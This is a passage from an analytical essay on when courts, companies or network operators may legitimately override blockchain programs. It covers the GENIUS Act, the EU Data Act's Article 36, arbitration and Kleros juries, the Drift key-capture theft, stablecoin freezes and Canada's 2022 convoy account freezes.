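Such a policy does not bind the code, which accepts nine signatures whether or not the criteria are met. But it would give ARB holders a standard for judging the council's members afterwards, and a court could use the same standard when hearing a complaint from someone whose ether the council had moved by mistake. Thieves could also read the policy, and if it allowed action only on thefts above $10 million, they would have a reason to steal less than that.

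Builders can instead write some limits into the code. They could give the council an emergency function that can only send assets to a holding address, where they stay until a vote releases them. The council followed that procedure with the Kelp ether, but it didn't have to, because it could have replaced the code and sent the ether anywhere.

### What the GENIUS Act requires

For stablecoins, American law will soon take part of this choice away from builders. Under the U.S. Congress' *GENIUS Act* (2025), which takes effect by 18 January 2027 at the latest, a company may issue payment stablecoins only if it "has the technological capability to comply, and will comply" with any lawful order. The Act defines a lawful order as one that:

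- is final and valid, and comes from a court or an authorised federal agency acting under federal law;
- requires the issuer to seize, freeze, burn (destroy) or block the transfer of its stablecoins;
- identifies the stablecoins or accounts "with reasonable particularity"; and
- is open to review or appeal.

An agency can therefore issue the order without asking a judge first, as long as someone can challenge it later. The word "final" may cause disputes, because most freezing orders are temporary. An order from the Abu Dhabi court in the Binance case would not qualify, because that court does not act under American federal law. An issuer might obey it anyway.

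A separate clause requires issuers to be able to block transactions that break federal or state law. The law firm Steptoe, in *The GENIUS Act and Financial Crimes Compliance*, reads it as covering transfers between third parties as well as the issuer's own sales. Under that reading, issuers would have to monitor what third parties do with their tokens.

Exchanges in the United States may not offer a foreign company's stablecoin unless that company can and will obey lawful orders. This requirement matters to Tether, which is now based in El Salvador. O'Donoghue reports in *Foreign stablecoins face new US compliance hurdle under GENIUS Act proposal* that the Treasury has proposed rules to implement the requirement and is considering whether platforms should check that a token's code contains functions to seize, freeze and burn it.

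The Act requires a means of lawful correction from companies that promise to redeem their stablecoins, but largely leaves alone systems without a controller. Its definition of a payment stablecoin requires an issuer who is obliged to redeem it, so a token backed only by code that nobody has promised to redeem probably falls outside it. People who write blockchain software or add blocks do not count as service providers, and the Act's restrictions on who may issue and sell stablecoins exempt direct transfers between two individuals.

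### Article 36 of the Data Act

The European Union's *Data Act* (2023) introduced a similar duty for a much smaller group of programs. The act governs, among other things, access to data from connected products, and Article 36 covers smart contracts that carry out data-sharing agreements. For example, if a car owner lets an insurer receive driving data, a smart contract could release the data every month and collect the payment. Article 36 does not cover lending programs or stablecoins.

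Article 36 of the EU Data Act, reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Chapter VIII*, requires whoever sells an application using smart contracts, or deploys them for others as a business, to ensure that "a mechanism exists to terminate the continued execution of transactions". The German regulator's page *smart contract* also lists resistance to errors and manipulation, data archiving and strict access control. Unlike the GENIUS Act, Article 36 does not tie the mechanism to court orders, and it does not settle who is entitled to have it used.

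Article 36 was still in force in early December 2026. The European Commission proposed deleting it in the Digital Omnibus in November 2025, and the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, kept the deletion. Both texts argue that no agreed standards exist, that terms such as "robustness" are unclear, and that a stop mechanism may be incompatible with decentralised blockchains. A policy paper from the Frankfurt School (2026) also supports the deletion and calls the provision impracticable.

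Brando Benifei, who is drafting the opinion of the European Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, wants to keep the article. The Parliament's *Draft Opinion of the Committee on Legal Affairs* (2026) accepts that the legal uncertainty needs fixing but warns that deleting the article would remove minimum safeguards from automated data sharing. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects the Parliament to settle its position in February.

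The argument about blockchains is weaker than the one about standards. Many smart contracts on public blockchains already have a pause function, and using it does not alter any past entry. The duty conflicts only with programs whose builders want nobody in control. But vendors can reasonably complain about having to certify that a program is robust when there is no agreed test of robustness.

### Arbitrators and escrow

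A stop button prevents further harm but doesn't decide who should get the tokens. Builders can send that question to arbitrators, private decision-makers whose awards courts will usually enforce. Travers Smith notes that even Aave and Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, now have terms of use with clauses on governing law and where disputes are heard. The American Arbitration Association (2026) advises companies to settle these matters when they design a smart contract, along with who bears the risk if a price feed is wrong and whether the parties can get emergency relief or a technical expert's review.

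An arbitration clause binds only people who accepted it. The borrower in the wrong-price loan could use one against the company behind the program if it was in the terms she agreed to. The stranger may never have seen those terms, and a thief will ignore them. An award also doesn't move tokens by itself, so if the loser refuses to pay, the winner has to ask a court to enforce it.

Escrow avoids the second problem. The buyer, the seller and an arbitrator each hold a key to the disputed money, and any two of them can release it. If the buyer and seller agree, they can release it without the arbitrator. If they disagree, the arbitrator signs with one of them but cannot take the money alone. The drawbacks are that the money sits idle until two of them sign and that the arrangement doesn't cover assets outside the escrow.

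Arnone and Giacalone (2026), in *Designing Inclusive Crypto-Asset Dispute Resolution*, would limit smart contracts to registering disputes, holding money and carrying out agreed settlements. AI would help people without legal training describe their claim and organise the evidence, and human mediators or lawyers would keep authority over anything needing judgement. They apply the design to imagined disputes, and nobody has yet tested it on real ones.

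#### Kleros

Kleros, which has run on Ethereum since 2018, replaces the single arbitrator with a jury. People who want to serve lock up Kleros's token as a stake, and the software draws jurors at random, with odds proportional to their stakes. The jurors read the evidence and vote, and a connected escrow contract pays the winner. Jurors who voted with the majority earn a fee and share tokens taken from those who did not.

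In theory, a juror who expects the others to vote honestly will do best by voting honestly too. However, jurors are rewarded for agreeing with the majority, not for being right. In a technical case where the obvious answer is wrong, a juror who reads carefully and finds the mistake is likely to lose money.

A losing party can appeal to a jury roughly twice as large, which makes the verdict harder to buy only if honest jurors hold most of the staked tokens. An attacker who holds 30% of the staked tokens has about a 22% chance of controlling a jury of three, 13% for a jury of seven and 5% for a jury of fifteen. For an attacker who holds 60%, the chance rises from 65% to 71% to 79%.

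Ordinary courts have had little to do with Kleros, because the escrow pays out without them. They matter when the disputed thing is outside the blockchain. In 2021 a court in the Mexican state of Jalisco enforced an award in a dispute between a landlord and a tenant. Their contract required an arbitrator to put the dispute to Kleros and adopt the answer. The arbitrator did so and wrote an award that the court could treat like any other.

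The case is a good model for using Kleros, but it is weak evidence that courts would enforce a Kleros verdict on its own. The court had an award signed by an identifiable person, so it did not have to decide whether an anonymous vote counts as arbitration. The 1958 New York Convention, under which most countries enforce each other's arbitral awards, lets courts refuse if a party could not present its case or if enforcement would violate public policy. A losing party could invoke those grounds by arguing that it could not check the jurors for bias and that they were paid to agree with each other.

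#### An AI arbitrator

In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association began offering an AI arbitrator for construction disputes that both sides agree to have decided on documents alone. The software summarises each side's claims and prompts the parties to confirm that its summaries are accurate. It then drafts a reasoned award, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and signs.

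The confirmation step is useful because it lets the people who know the facts correct factual errors before the decision. The sign-off is the kind of review that Polish clerks and many experimental subjects did badly, although an experienced arbitrator with the whole file has more information than they did. A missed error would be hard to correct afterward, because American courts can set an award aside for corruption, evident bias or similar faults in the process, but generally not for errors of fact or law. It would help to know how often the human arbitrators change the draft and how many deliberately planted errors they catch.

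### When the wrong people hold the power

The main objection to all these powers is that somebody can capture them, as happened at Drift on 1 April 2026. According to Travers Smith, attackers posing as a trading firm won the trust of people who worked on the platform, then obtained advance approval from the holders of its administrative authority. With no waiting period in force, the attackers used that authority to change the platform's rules, which the code carried out as if the administrators had ordered it, and took about $285 million in twelve minutes.

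Requiring several signatures protects against one careless or dishonest person, but it works much less well when the same deception can reach all the signers. A waiting period would have helped more if somebody had been watching, because the changes would have been public before they took effect. Drift's users have had to rely on compensation instead. Tether committed $127.5 million to a recovery fund, which will issue tokens representing each user's claim.

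The Kelp theft happened seventeen days later, and Arbitrum's council used the same kind of authority to secure about $71 million. Two cases are too few to show whether such powers save more money than they lose. Programs without them also lose money, as The DAO did when nobody could pause it.

| Design | Speed of correction | Exposure to capture | Exposure to court orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| No controller, such as Tornado Cash | None, short of a fork | No keys to capture, but errors in the code are permanent | Courts can reach only the people around it |
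| Pause key | Minutes, but it only stops things | A captor can halt the program but not empty it | A court can order a stop, not a return |
| Stablecoin freeze list | Minutes to days | A captor could block any holder | High, and soon a condition of doing business in the United States |
| Upgrade keys without a delay | One transaction, once enough people sign | Highest, as at Drift | High if courts can find the key holders |
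| Upgrades by vote, with a delay | Weeks; about 35 days on Arbitrum | Lower, because users can leave first | Orders are hard to address and slow to carry out |
| Escrow with an arbitrator or jury | Days to weeks | Limited to the money in escrow | Courts can order the parties to sign |

A thief or a court can most easily use the fast designs, because the code checks only the signatures, not the reason for them. If a platform holds small sums that users can withdraw at any time, a pause key and a slow upgrade are probably enough. Stablecoin customers already trust the issuer with their dollars, so a freeze list adds less risk there than it would to a program that people chose because nobody controls it.

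Even honest key holders can be fooled by a false order. In 2021 Apple and Meta gave customer details to hackers who had sent forged police requests, Bloomberg reported the following year. Courts could make forgery harder. *Digital Judgment* (Asanaliyev, 2026) reports that since March 2023 more than 3,500 Chinese courts have served electronic documents that recipients can check against a national judicial blockchain, so a bank told to release a debtor's deposit can confirm that the order is real. American courts have no formal way of recognising judgments recorded like this, and the paper proposes that they accept those that meet strict standards of authentication, due process and judicial oversight. The check proves only that a court issued the order, so it would also authenticate orders from courts that help to jail a government's critics.

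## When is an override legitimate?

Many blockchain users think that no court or government has the right to change what a program has done, even if it can. Some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

### The case for the code

One reason is consent. John Perry Barlow, a co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, published *A Declaration of the Independence of Cyberspace* in February 1996, after the United States passed a law against indecent speech online. He wrote that governments derive their just powers from the consent of the governed, and told them, "You have neither solicited nor received ours." He wanted the users of cyberspace to address wrongs there "by our means". He could therefore have accepted the fork in which Ethereum's own users returned The DAO's ether, and still rejected a court order with the same effect.

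The users who refused that fork, and kept the old record as Ethereum Classic, opposed any correction. Ethereum's website had promised programs that would run exactly as written, without interference by third parties. Ethereum Classic's supporters argued that a network that decides who deserves the money becomes a court. They also feared that one rescue would lead to others, but Ethereum's users rejected the Parity rescue less than two years later. Arbitrum better supports this fear, because its council moved ether without the holder's key in April 2026 and again in October.

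Consent justifies less than these arguments assume. Few of The DAO's investors could have found its flaw by reading the code. They accepted the risk that the code was faulty, but accepting a risk does not give somebody else the right to profit from it. A man who walks home through a rough area accepts some risk of robbery, but a robber still has no right to his wallet. The argument from consent is stronger for professionals, such as the market makers in *Quoine*, who knew that programs would trade with each other without supervision.

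Some of the people affected by a self-executing system never consented to its rules. Suppose a thief steals tokens, locks them in a lending program as collateral and never repays the loan. The program's rules let a stranger repay it and take the tokens. The thief, the lenders and the stranger all accepted those rules, but the tokens' owner may never have heard of the program.

The law also stops people from signing away certain protections. According to *Smart Contracts and Automation of Private Relationships* (2021), a book chapter, most scholars think the EU's rules on unfair consumer terms cover terms written in code. Those rules target terms that hinder consumers from going to court or bind them to conditions they had no real chance to read. The chapter proposes applying the limits on enforcing ordinary contracts equally to smart contracts. If a landlord needs a court's permission to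 evict a tenant, he would also need it before using a program to lock her out. But the chapter warns against being too strict, because automatic enforcement saves money and could lower prices for customers who pay on time.

Defenders of code also point out that users can leave, which is valuable before a loss. The borrower in the wrong-price loan could have repaid and withdrawn her tokens before the feed failed, but afterwards she had nothing left to withdraw. Leaving is more useful when users disagree about an override. Ethereum Classic's supporters kept using the record without the fork, whereas someone who loses in a country's highest court is bound by the result.

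Another argument is that code gives certainty. *Freedom to (Smart) Contract* (Sillanpää, 2020) sets out the advocates' claims that anyone can read a program and predict what it will do, so deals cost less, and that nobody can bribe or threaten a blockchain as they might a judge. Sillanpää replies that a blockchain cannot assess whether a contract is fair or deal with mistake and fraud. The certainty is also limited. The borrower could predict what the lending program would do at a price of $12,000, but not that the feed would report that price wrongly.

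A blockchain shows a buyer that the seller can transfer the tokens, but it takes a legal rule to assure the buyer that no earlier owner will claim them back. In their CLS Blue Sky Blog essay, Carla Reyes, Andrea Tosato and Andrew Hinkes describe 2022 amendments to the Uniform Commercial Code that provide this assurance by giving qualifying buyers of some digital assets clean title.

Vitalik Buterin, one of Ethereum's founders, made a more careful argument in a 2020 essay on "credible neutrality". A system is credibly neutral if anyone can see from its design that it does not favour or disfavour particular people. He advised designers to keep specific people and outcomes out of the rules, publish the code, keep it simple and rarely change it. Such neutrality helps explain why people who distrust each other might agree to share a system. An override aimed at one address breaks the first guideline,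 as did the 2016 fork, which Buterin had supported. His essay accepts that a system must also work well.

Treating everyone alike can still be unfair. For example, a program that accepts any valid signature treats a thief who has copied an owner's key the same as the owner.

The last argument is that states abuse their power. In *Farewell to Westphalia*, Hope and Ludlow (2025) argue that blockchains would let communities govern themselves without central authorities, which they consider prone to tyranny and corruption. In Mexico, they write, a single notary's office used to keep the record of who owned a property, so an owner could lose her land through a bribe or a threat. A record shared by thousands of computers would make that fraud much harder. But if a thief took the owner's private key, somebody would still have to decide whose land it was.

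The book has sections headed "Nothing is 100% trustless" and "Nothing is 100% decentralised". It also cites a World Bank study from 2000 that attributed 44% of the world's wealth to the activity of governments. Hope and Ludlow use the figure to show how much depends on good governance. If it is roughly right, people could also lose a great deal by abandoning governments before the replacement works.

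### The case for the state

The sociologist Max Weber defined the state in a 1919 lecture as the community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Public blockchains cast doubt on whether that claim still succeeds. In *In DeFi, code is not law* (2023), Byrne, a lawyer who drafts technology contracts, thinks that stopping crypto would now take more force than any one state can muster. He allows one exception to its mathematical defences, the "$5 wrench attack", in which a criminal threatens or beats the owner until he gives up his key, and against which the owner needs the police.

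Weber meant force that people accept as legitimate, and they may accept it out of habit or for bad reasons, so his definition does not settle whether a particular override is rightful. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz proposed a more demanding test in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). Under this test, an authority is normally justified if people will do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directions than by relying on their own judgement.

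Suppose the borrower and the stranger both sincerely believe the tokens are theirs. Each has reason to want a fair result, but neither is a good judge of their own claim. A judge who hears both is more likely to get it right, so both should accept the ruling. The same test justifies some deference to code, because lenders and borrowers do better under a fixed rule for selling collateral than they would by arguing about every fall in price. That reason no longer applies when the code uses the wrong price.

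On Raz's view, a government can have legitimate authority over some people or matters but not others. If a government wants to seize an exile's savings because he criticised it, he does not act better by obeying. Raz's test therefore supports the state only when its courts and officials are likely to decide better than the people they direct.

In *Technological Due Process* (2008), an article about government software, the law professor Danielle Citron described what this condition could require in practice. She reported that Colorado's benefits system contained more than 900 rules that programmers had mistranslated from the law. People who lost benefits often could not find out why, and appeals officials tended to trust the computer. She proposed that agencies record the rules behind each decision, give people proper notice, publish the code, and let the public comment on policies before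 programmers build them in. Her argument supports courts and fair procedure more than state power in general, because the software she wanted people to be able to challenge belonged to governments.

Drawing on the legal scholar Mireille Hildebrandt, Zatti argues in *The Challenge of Technology-Based Decentralization to the Traditional Legal Paradigm* that a written rule leaves a gap before enforcement in which people can argue about what the rule means and whether it fits their case. A self-executing system closes that gap by applying the rule as soon as its conditions are met. An override can reopen the argument, but only after the harm is done.

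Reyes, Tosato and Hinkes argue in the CLS Blue Sky Blog essay that authority passes only from law to code. A legislature can attach legal consequences to what a program does, as in the 2022 amendments, or people can adopt a program through a contract, a trust or a company. If people rely on code alone, the law may fill the gaps for them. A federal judge in California allowed a claim over a $55 million theft from bZx, the trading platform that became Ooki, to proceed, reasoning that holders of its tokens could be partners and so personally liable. This argument explains where legal rights come from, but not when a court should override what a program has done.

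### Outside the law's categories

Primavera De Filippi, Morshed Mannan and Wessel Reijers take a position between the two sides in *The Alegality of Blockchain Technology* (2022). They borrow "alegal" from the legal philosopher Hans Lindahl, who used it for acts that do not fit a legal order's categories of legal and illegal. On their account, a blockchain can do things that lawmakers did not anticipate and that the law has difficulty reaching, but it is not above the law. A state can still put pressure on the people around the blockchain or change its legal categories.

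Zatti thinks the claim goes too far. He points out that Ethereum's users intervened after the theft from The DAO, even though the network was highly decentralised, and that courts have long dealt with offshore banks and file-sharing networks. In his view, decentralisation makes enforcement difficult but doesn't give anyone immunity.

He is right about immunity, but existing legal categories do not always fit these systems. In the Tornado Cash case, the judges ruled that an unchangeable program was not property because nobody could own it, and they left Congress to fill the gap. The 2022 amendments filled a gap like this in advance. Where legislators have not acted, a judge faced with such a program has to either stretch the meaning of an existing legal term or admit that the law does not cover the case.

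### Six standards

Both sides have good points, and together these suggest what an override should satisfy.

Whoever overrides the system should be able to point to a rule, made before the event, that gives them the legal authority to do so. This answers much of the argument from certainty, because users can plan around a power they know about.

The court or agency needs jurisdiction, meaning a real connection to the people or assets involved. Barlow's complaint about uninvited government is much weaker if the defendant or victim lives in the country or a local company holds the assets.

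**Reasons.** The person affected should learn why it happened, in enough detail to point out an error.

**Notice and a hearing.** Anyone who stands to lose should be able to respond before the result becomes final. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the US Supreme Court decided how much procedure is due by weighing what the person could lose, the risk of a mistake and how much more procedure would reduce it, and the cost to the government. A thief with advance warning could move stolen tokens within seconds, so in theft cases the hearing has to come soon after the override.

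An override should be proportionate, doing no more harm than its purpose requires. Freezing tokens is better than transferring them while ownership is in dispute, and blocking one address is better than stopping a whole program.

**Appeal.** Somebody other than the original decision-maker should be able to reverse the override.

None of these depends on the decision-maker being a state, so they also apply to a network's users and to companies.

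| Standard | Vote by a system's operators | Court order against unknown persons | Company freeze with no court order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | The users' agreement, if they made one | Statute or the court's established powers | The company's terms, which some holders never accepted |
| Jurisdiction | Anyone on the network, in any country | Clear for local companies, doubtful for a holder nobody has located | Anyone holding the token, in any country |
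| Reasons | Public debate, but voters need not give reasons | Usually a written order or judgment | The holder may get none |
| Notice and hearing | Anyone may comment, but nobody has a right to a hearing | Notice after the order, and a hearing if the holder comes forward | Usually no notice, and any hearing is up to the company |
| Proportionality | Can target a few balances, but may split the network | The judge can limit the sum, the addresses and the duration | Blocks a whole address, often with no end date |
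| Appeal | Dissenters can keep the old record | The same court, then a higher one | The company itself, or a lawsuit |

Operators who vote on an override may be deciding their own claims, as The DAO's investors were if they also held ether. On Raz's test, the people who run a network have a good claim to authority over how its software should work, but a poor one over who owns what on it. Their case for an override is strongest when nobody seriously disputes the theft and they only hold the assets until someone impartial can decide who owns them.

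A court order against unknown persons does well on most of the standards. Its main defect, which the Oasis case raised, is that a holder who wants to stay anonymous may never come to court to answer. The Binance orders are easier to defend than most, because the FBI had traced the theft and Binance's lawyers sent notice to every bitcoin address they listed. In weaker cases, the judge has to rely on the claimant's duty to disclose the points against the claim.

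Company freezes look least legitimate in principle, but they are often the only override fast enough to work. In the opinion piece *Crypto*, the economist Santi (2026) reports that Tether made its first major freeze 37 minutes after the Binance thieves received the tokens. No court could have acted that quickly. Santi objects that Tether and Circle have a reason to unfreeze tokens slowly, because they keep earning interest on the reserves behind them. At about 4% a year, $3 billion in frozen tokens earns the issuers some $300,000 a day. He cites a count by the security firm BlockSec, which found that Tether unfroze only 3.6% of the addresses it blocked in 2025.

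That percentage alone does not show that Tether was wrong about the rest, since most of the holders may have been criminals. But two lawsuits in New York describe how hard it is for a holder to find out whether Tether was wrong. The payment company Conduit says that Tether has frozen $2.76 million of its money since September 2025 and referred the company to the Brazilian police, who had never targeted its address. Two Thai businessmen, who say they were never Tether's customers, are suing over $42.4 million. Tether disputes both claims, and no judge has ruled on either.

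A company could still act quickly and meet more of the standards if its freezes expired after a set period unless a court extended them. It could also set aside the interest for whoever turns out to own the tokens.

The exile's government could satisfy all six standards on paper and he would still lose, because the standards work only if the court is independent. Where courts are not independent, an asset that nobody can freeze may be a person's only protection. This is the best argument for making the code's outcome final, and its strength depends on where a person lives.

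### Canada's frozen accounts

Canada is a harder test for defenders of the state because its courts are independent. In late January 2022, a convoy of trucks reached Ottawa to protest against Covid-19 restrictions. Hundreds of vehicles blocked the streets around Parliament for about three weeks, with horns blaring and fumes seeping into homes, and other protesters blocked border crossings. On 14 February the government declared an emergency under the Emergencies Act, which no government had used since Parliament passed it in 1988.

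An order issued the next day required banks, crowdfunding platforms and other financial companies to freeze, without court approval, the property of anyone who took part, directly or indirectly, in the assemblies the government had banned. The Federal Court of Appeal describes the process in *Attorney General of Canada v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026). The police gave banks information about some 57 people and organisations, and the banks temporarily froze about 257 accounts. Banks also had to look for participants among their own customers, and the police advised them to "leverage the news". The police did not contact suspects before sharing their names, and the order provided no way to challenge a freeze. The government did not exempt people who shared an account with a protester, because it feared that protesters would use an exemption to get around the order.

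The freezes were short, since the order lasted only eight days, and by 22 February the police were telling banks that the people the police had named no longer seemed to be taking part in the protests. But the ban it enforced also covered people who had done nothing to disturb the peace, including protesters who simply walked over to an assembly where others were blocking traffic, and anyone who brought them food or water. Only the jurisdiction was beyond question, since these were mostly Canadian accounts at Canadian banks.

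In January 2024 a Federal Court judge, Richard Mosley, held that declaring an emergency was unreasonable. All three appeal judges agreed in January 2026. They found little hard evidence of serious violence outside one border town, and noted that the police had cleared most of the blockades under existing law. The freezes therefore had no legal authority.

The Federal Court of Appeal took a narrower view of the freezes themselves than Mosley had. Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search or seizure, but the judges read this as protecting privacy, not property, so a bank that only blocked an account had not "seized" it. They found that the government had violated the Charter by requiring banks to pass customers' financial details to the police without a warrant or any review. The judges suggested that the government could have required approval in advance,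 given banks reliable information and created a way to object.

The court did not decide whether the freezes violated the Canadian Bill of Rights, an older statute that protects property through due process of law. The nurse and the nurses' group who raised the issue had not had their accounts frozen, and the two men whose accounts had been frozen did not raise it. In a validly declared future emergency, a government might therefore still be able to freeze accounts without a hearing.

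The government has appealed. According to The Canadian Press' *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (2026), it accuses the judges of "second-guessing with the benefit of 20/20 hindsight" and says they should have asked whether officials acted reasonably on what they knew. In its favour, a public inquiry concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal threshold. The Supreme Court of Canada agreed on 22 October 2026 to hear the case. Its docket, *Attorney General of Canada, et al. v. Canadian Civil Liberties Association* (2026), schedules written arguments into May 2027 and gives no hearing date. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association, which brought one of the challenges, accepts in its *Emergencies Act Case* (2026) that such powers are necessary in extreme circumstances.

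The complaint about hindsight has some force, because ministers had to decide quickly, but part of the ruling rests on what they knew at the time. Canada's intelligence service had advised that the protests were not a threat to national security as the law defines it. An official requested another assessment on the day of the declaration, and the government went ahead without it. Administrative Law Matters' *Not Such an Emergency* (2026), a blog post whose author had helped lawyers for one of the challengers, notes that the judges also required a fuller justification because the consequences for individuals were so harsh. The same principle suits overrides in general, since an agency that takes someone's whole income should have to explain more than a platform that hides one post.

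The protesters' cryptocurrency was harder to reach. According to Fortune (2022), the police ordered regulated companies to stop transactions with 34 cryptocurrency wallets that had received 20 bitcoin, worth nearly $900,000. On 17 February an Ontario judge also issued a freezing order covering more than 100 wallet addresses. That order came from a private lawsuit, not a government request, according to *Mareva Injunction over Cryptocurrencies in the Freedom Convoy Class Action* (Jewett, Grant and Blinick, 2022). Ottawa residents, businesses and workers were seeking up to $20 million from organisers and supporters.

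This order meets nearly every standard better than the emergency freezes do. The claimants had to show a strong case, assets within the court's reach and a serious risk that the defendants would move them. The judge published detailed reasons and limited the order to ten days, after which the claimants would have to justify an extension. He heard only the claimants before making the order, as is usual with freezing orders. Its weak point is that he excused the claimants from the usual promise to compensate the defendants if the order proved unjustified.

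Nunchuk, which makes bitcoin wallet software, was one of the companies that received the order. Supporters of the protest had used its software to collect donations. The order required Nunchuk to freeze the assets and disclose information about them. In *Our North Star* (2025), Nunchuk's founder, Hugo Nguyen, recalls replying to the court that this was impossible because only the wallets' users had the private keys. He also notes that Nunchuk was not a Canadian company, and that two of his staff resigned because they feared for their families. CryptoSlate's *Crypto wallet tells court it will ‘be there to serve’* (2022) reports the company's statement that email addresses were the only user data it stored.

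The company's answer covered only half of the order. Jewett and colleagues point out that a company that cannot freeze anything may still have to tell a court what it knows about its users, and an email address can be enough to identify someone. Whether an Ontario court could have enforced disclosure against a foreign company is a separate question.

Nguyen presents the order as part of the government's crackdown, but the plaintiffs were suing over weeks of noise and blocked streets outside their homes and businesses. His software protected donors from an emergency measure that the courts later found unlawful, but it also protected them from an ordinary court order in favour of people who may have had a good claim. Nobody has found a way to build a wallet that provides the first protection without the second.
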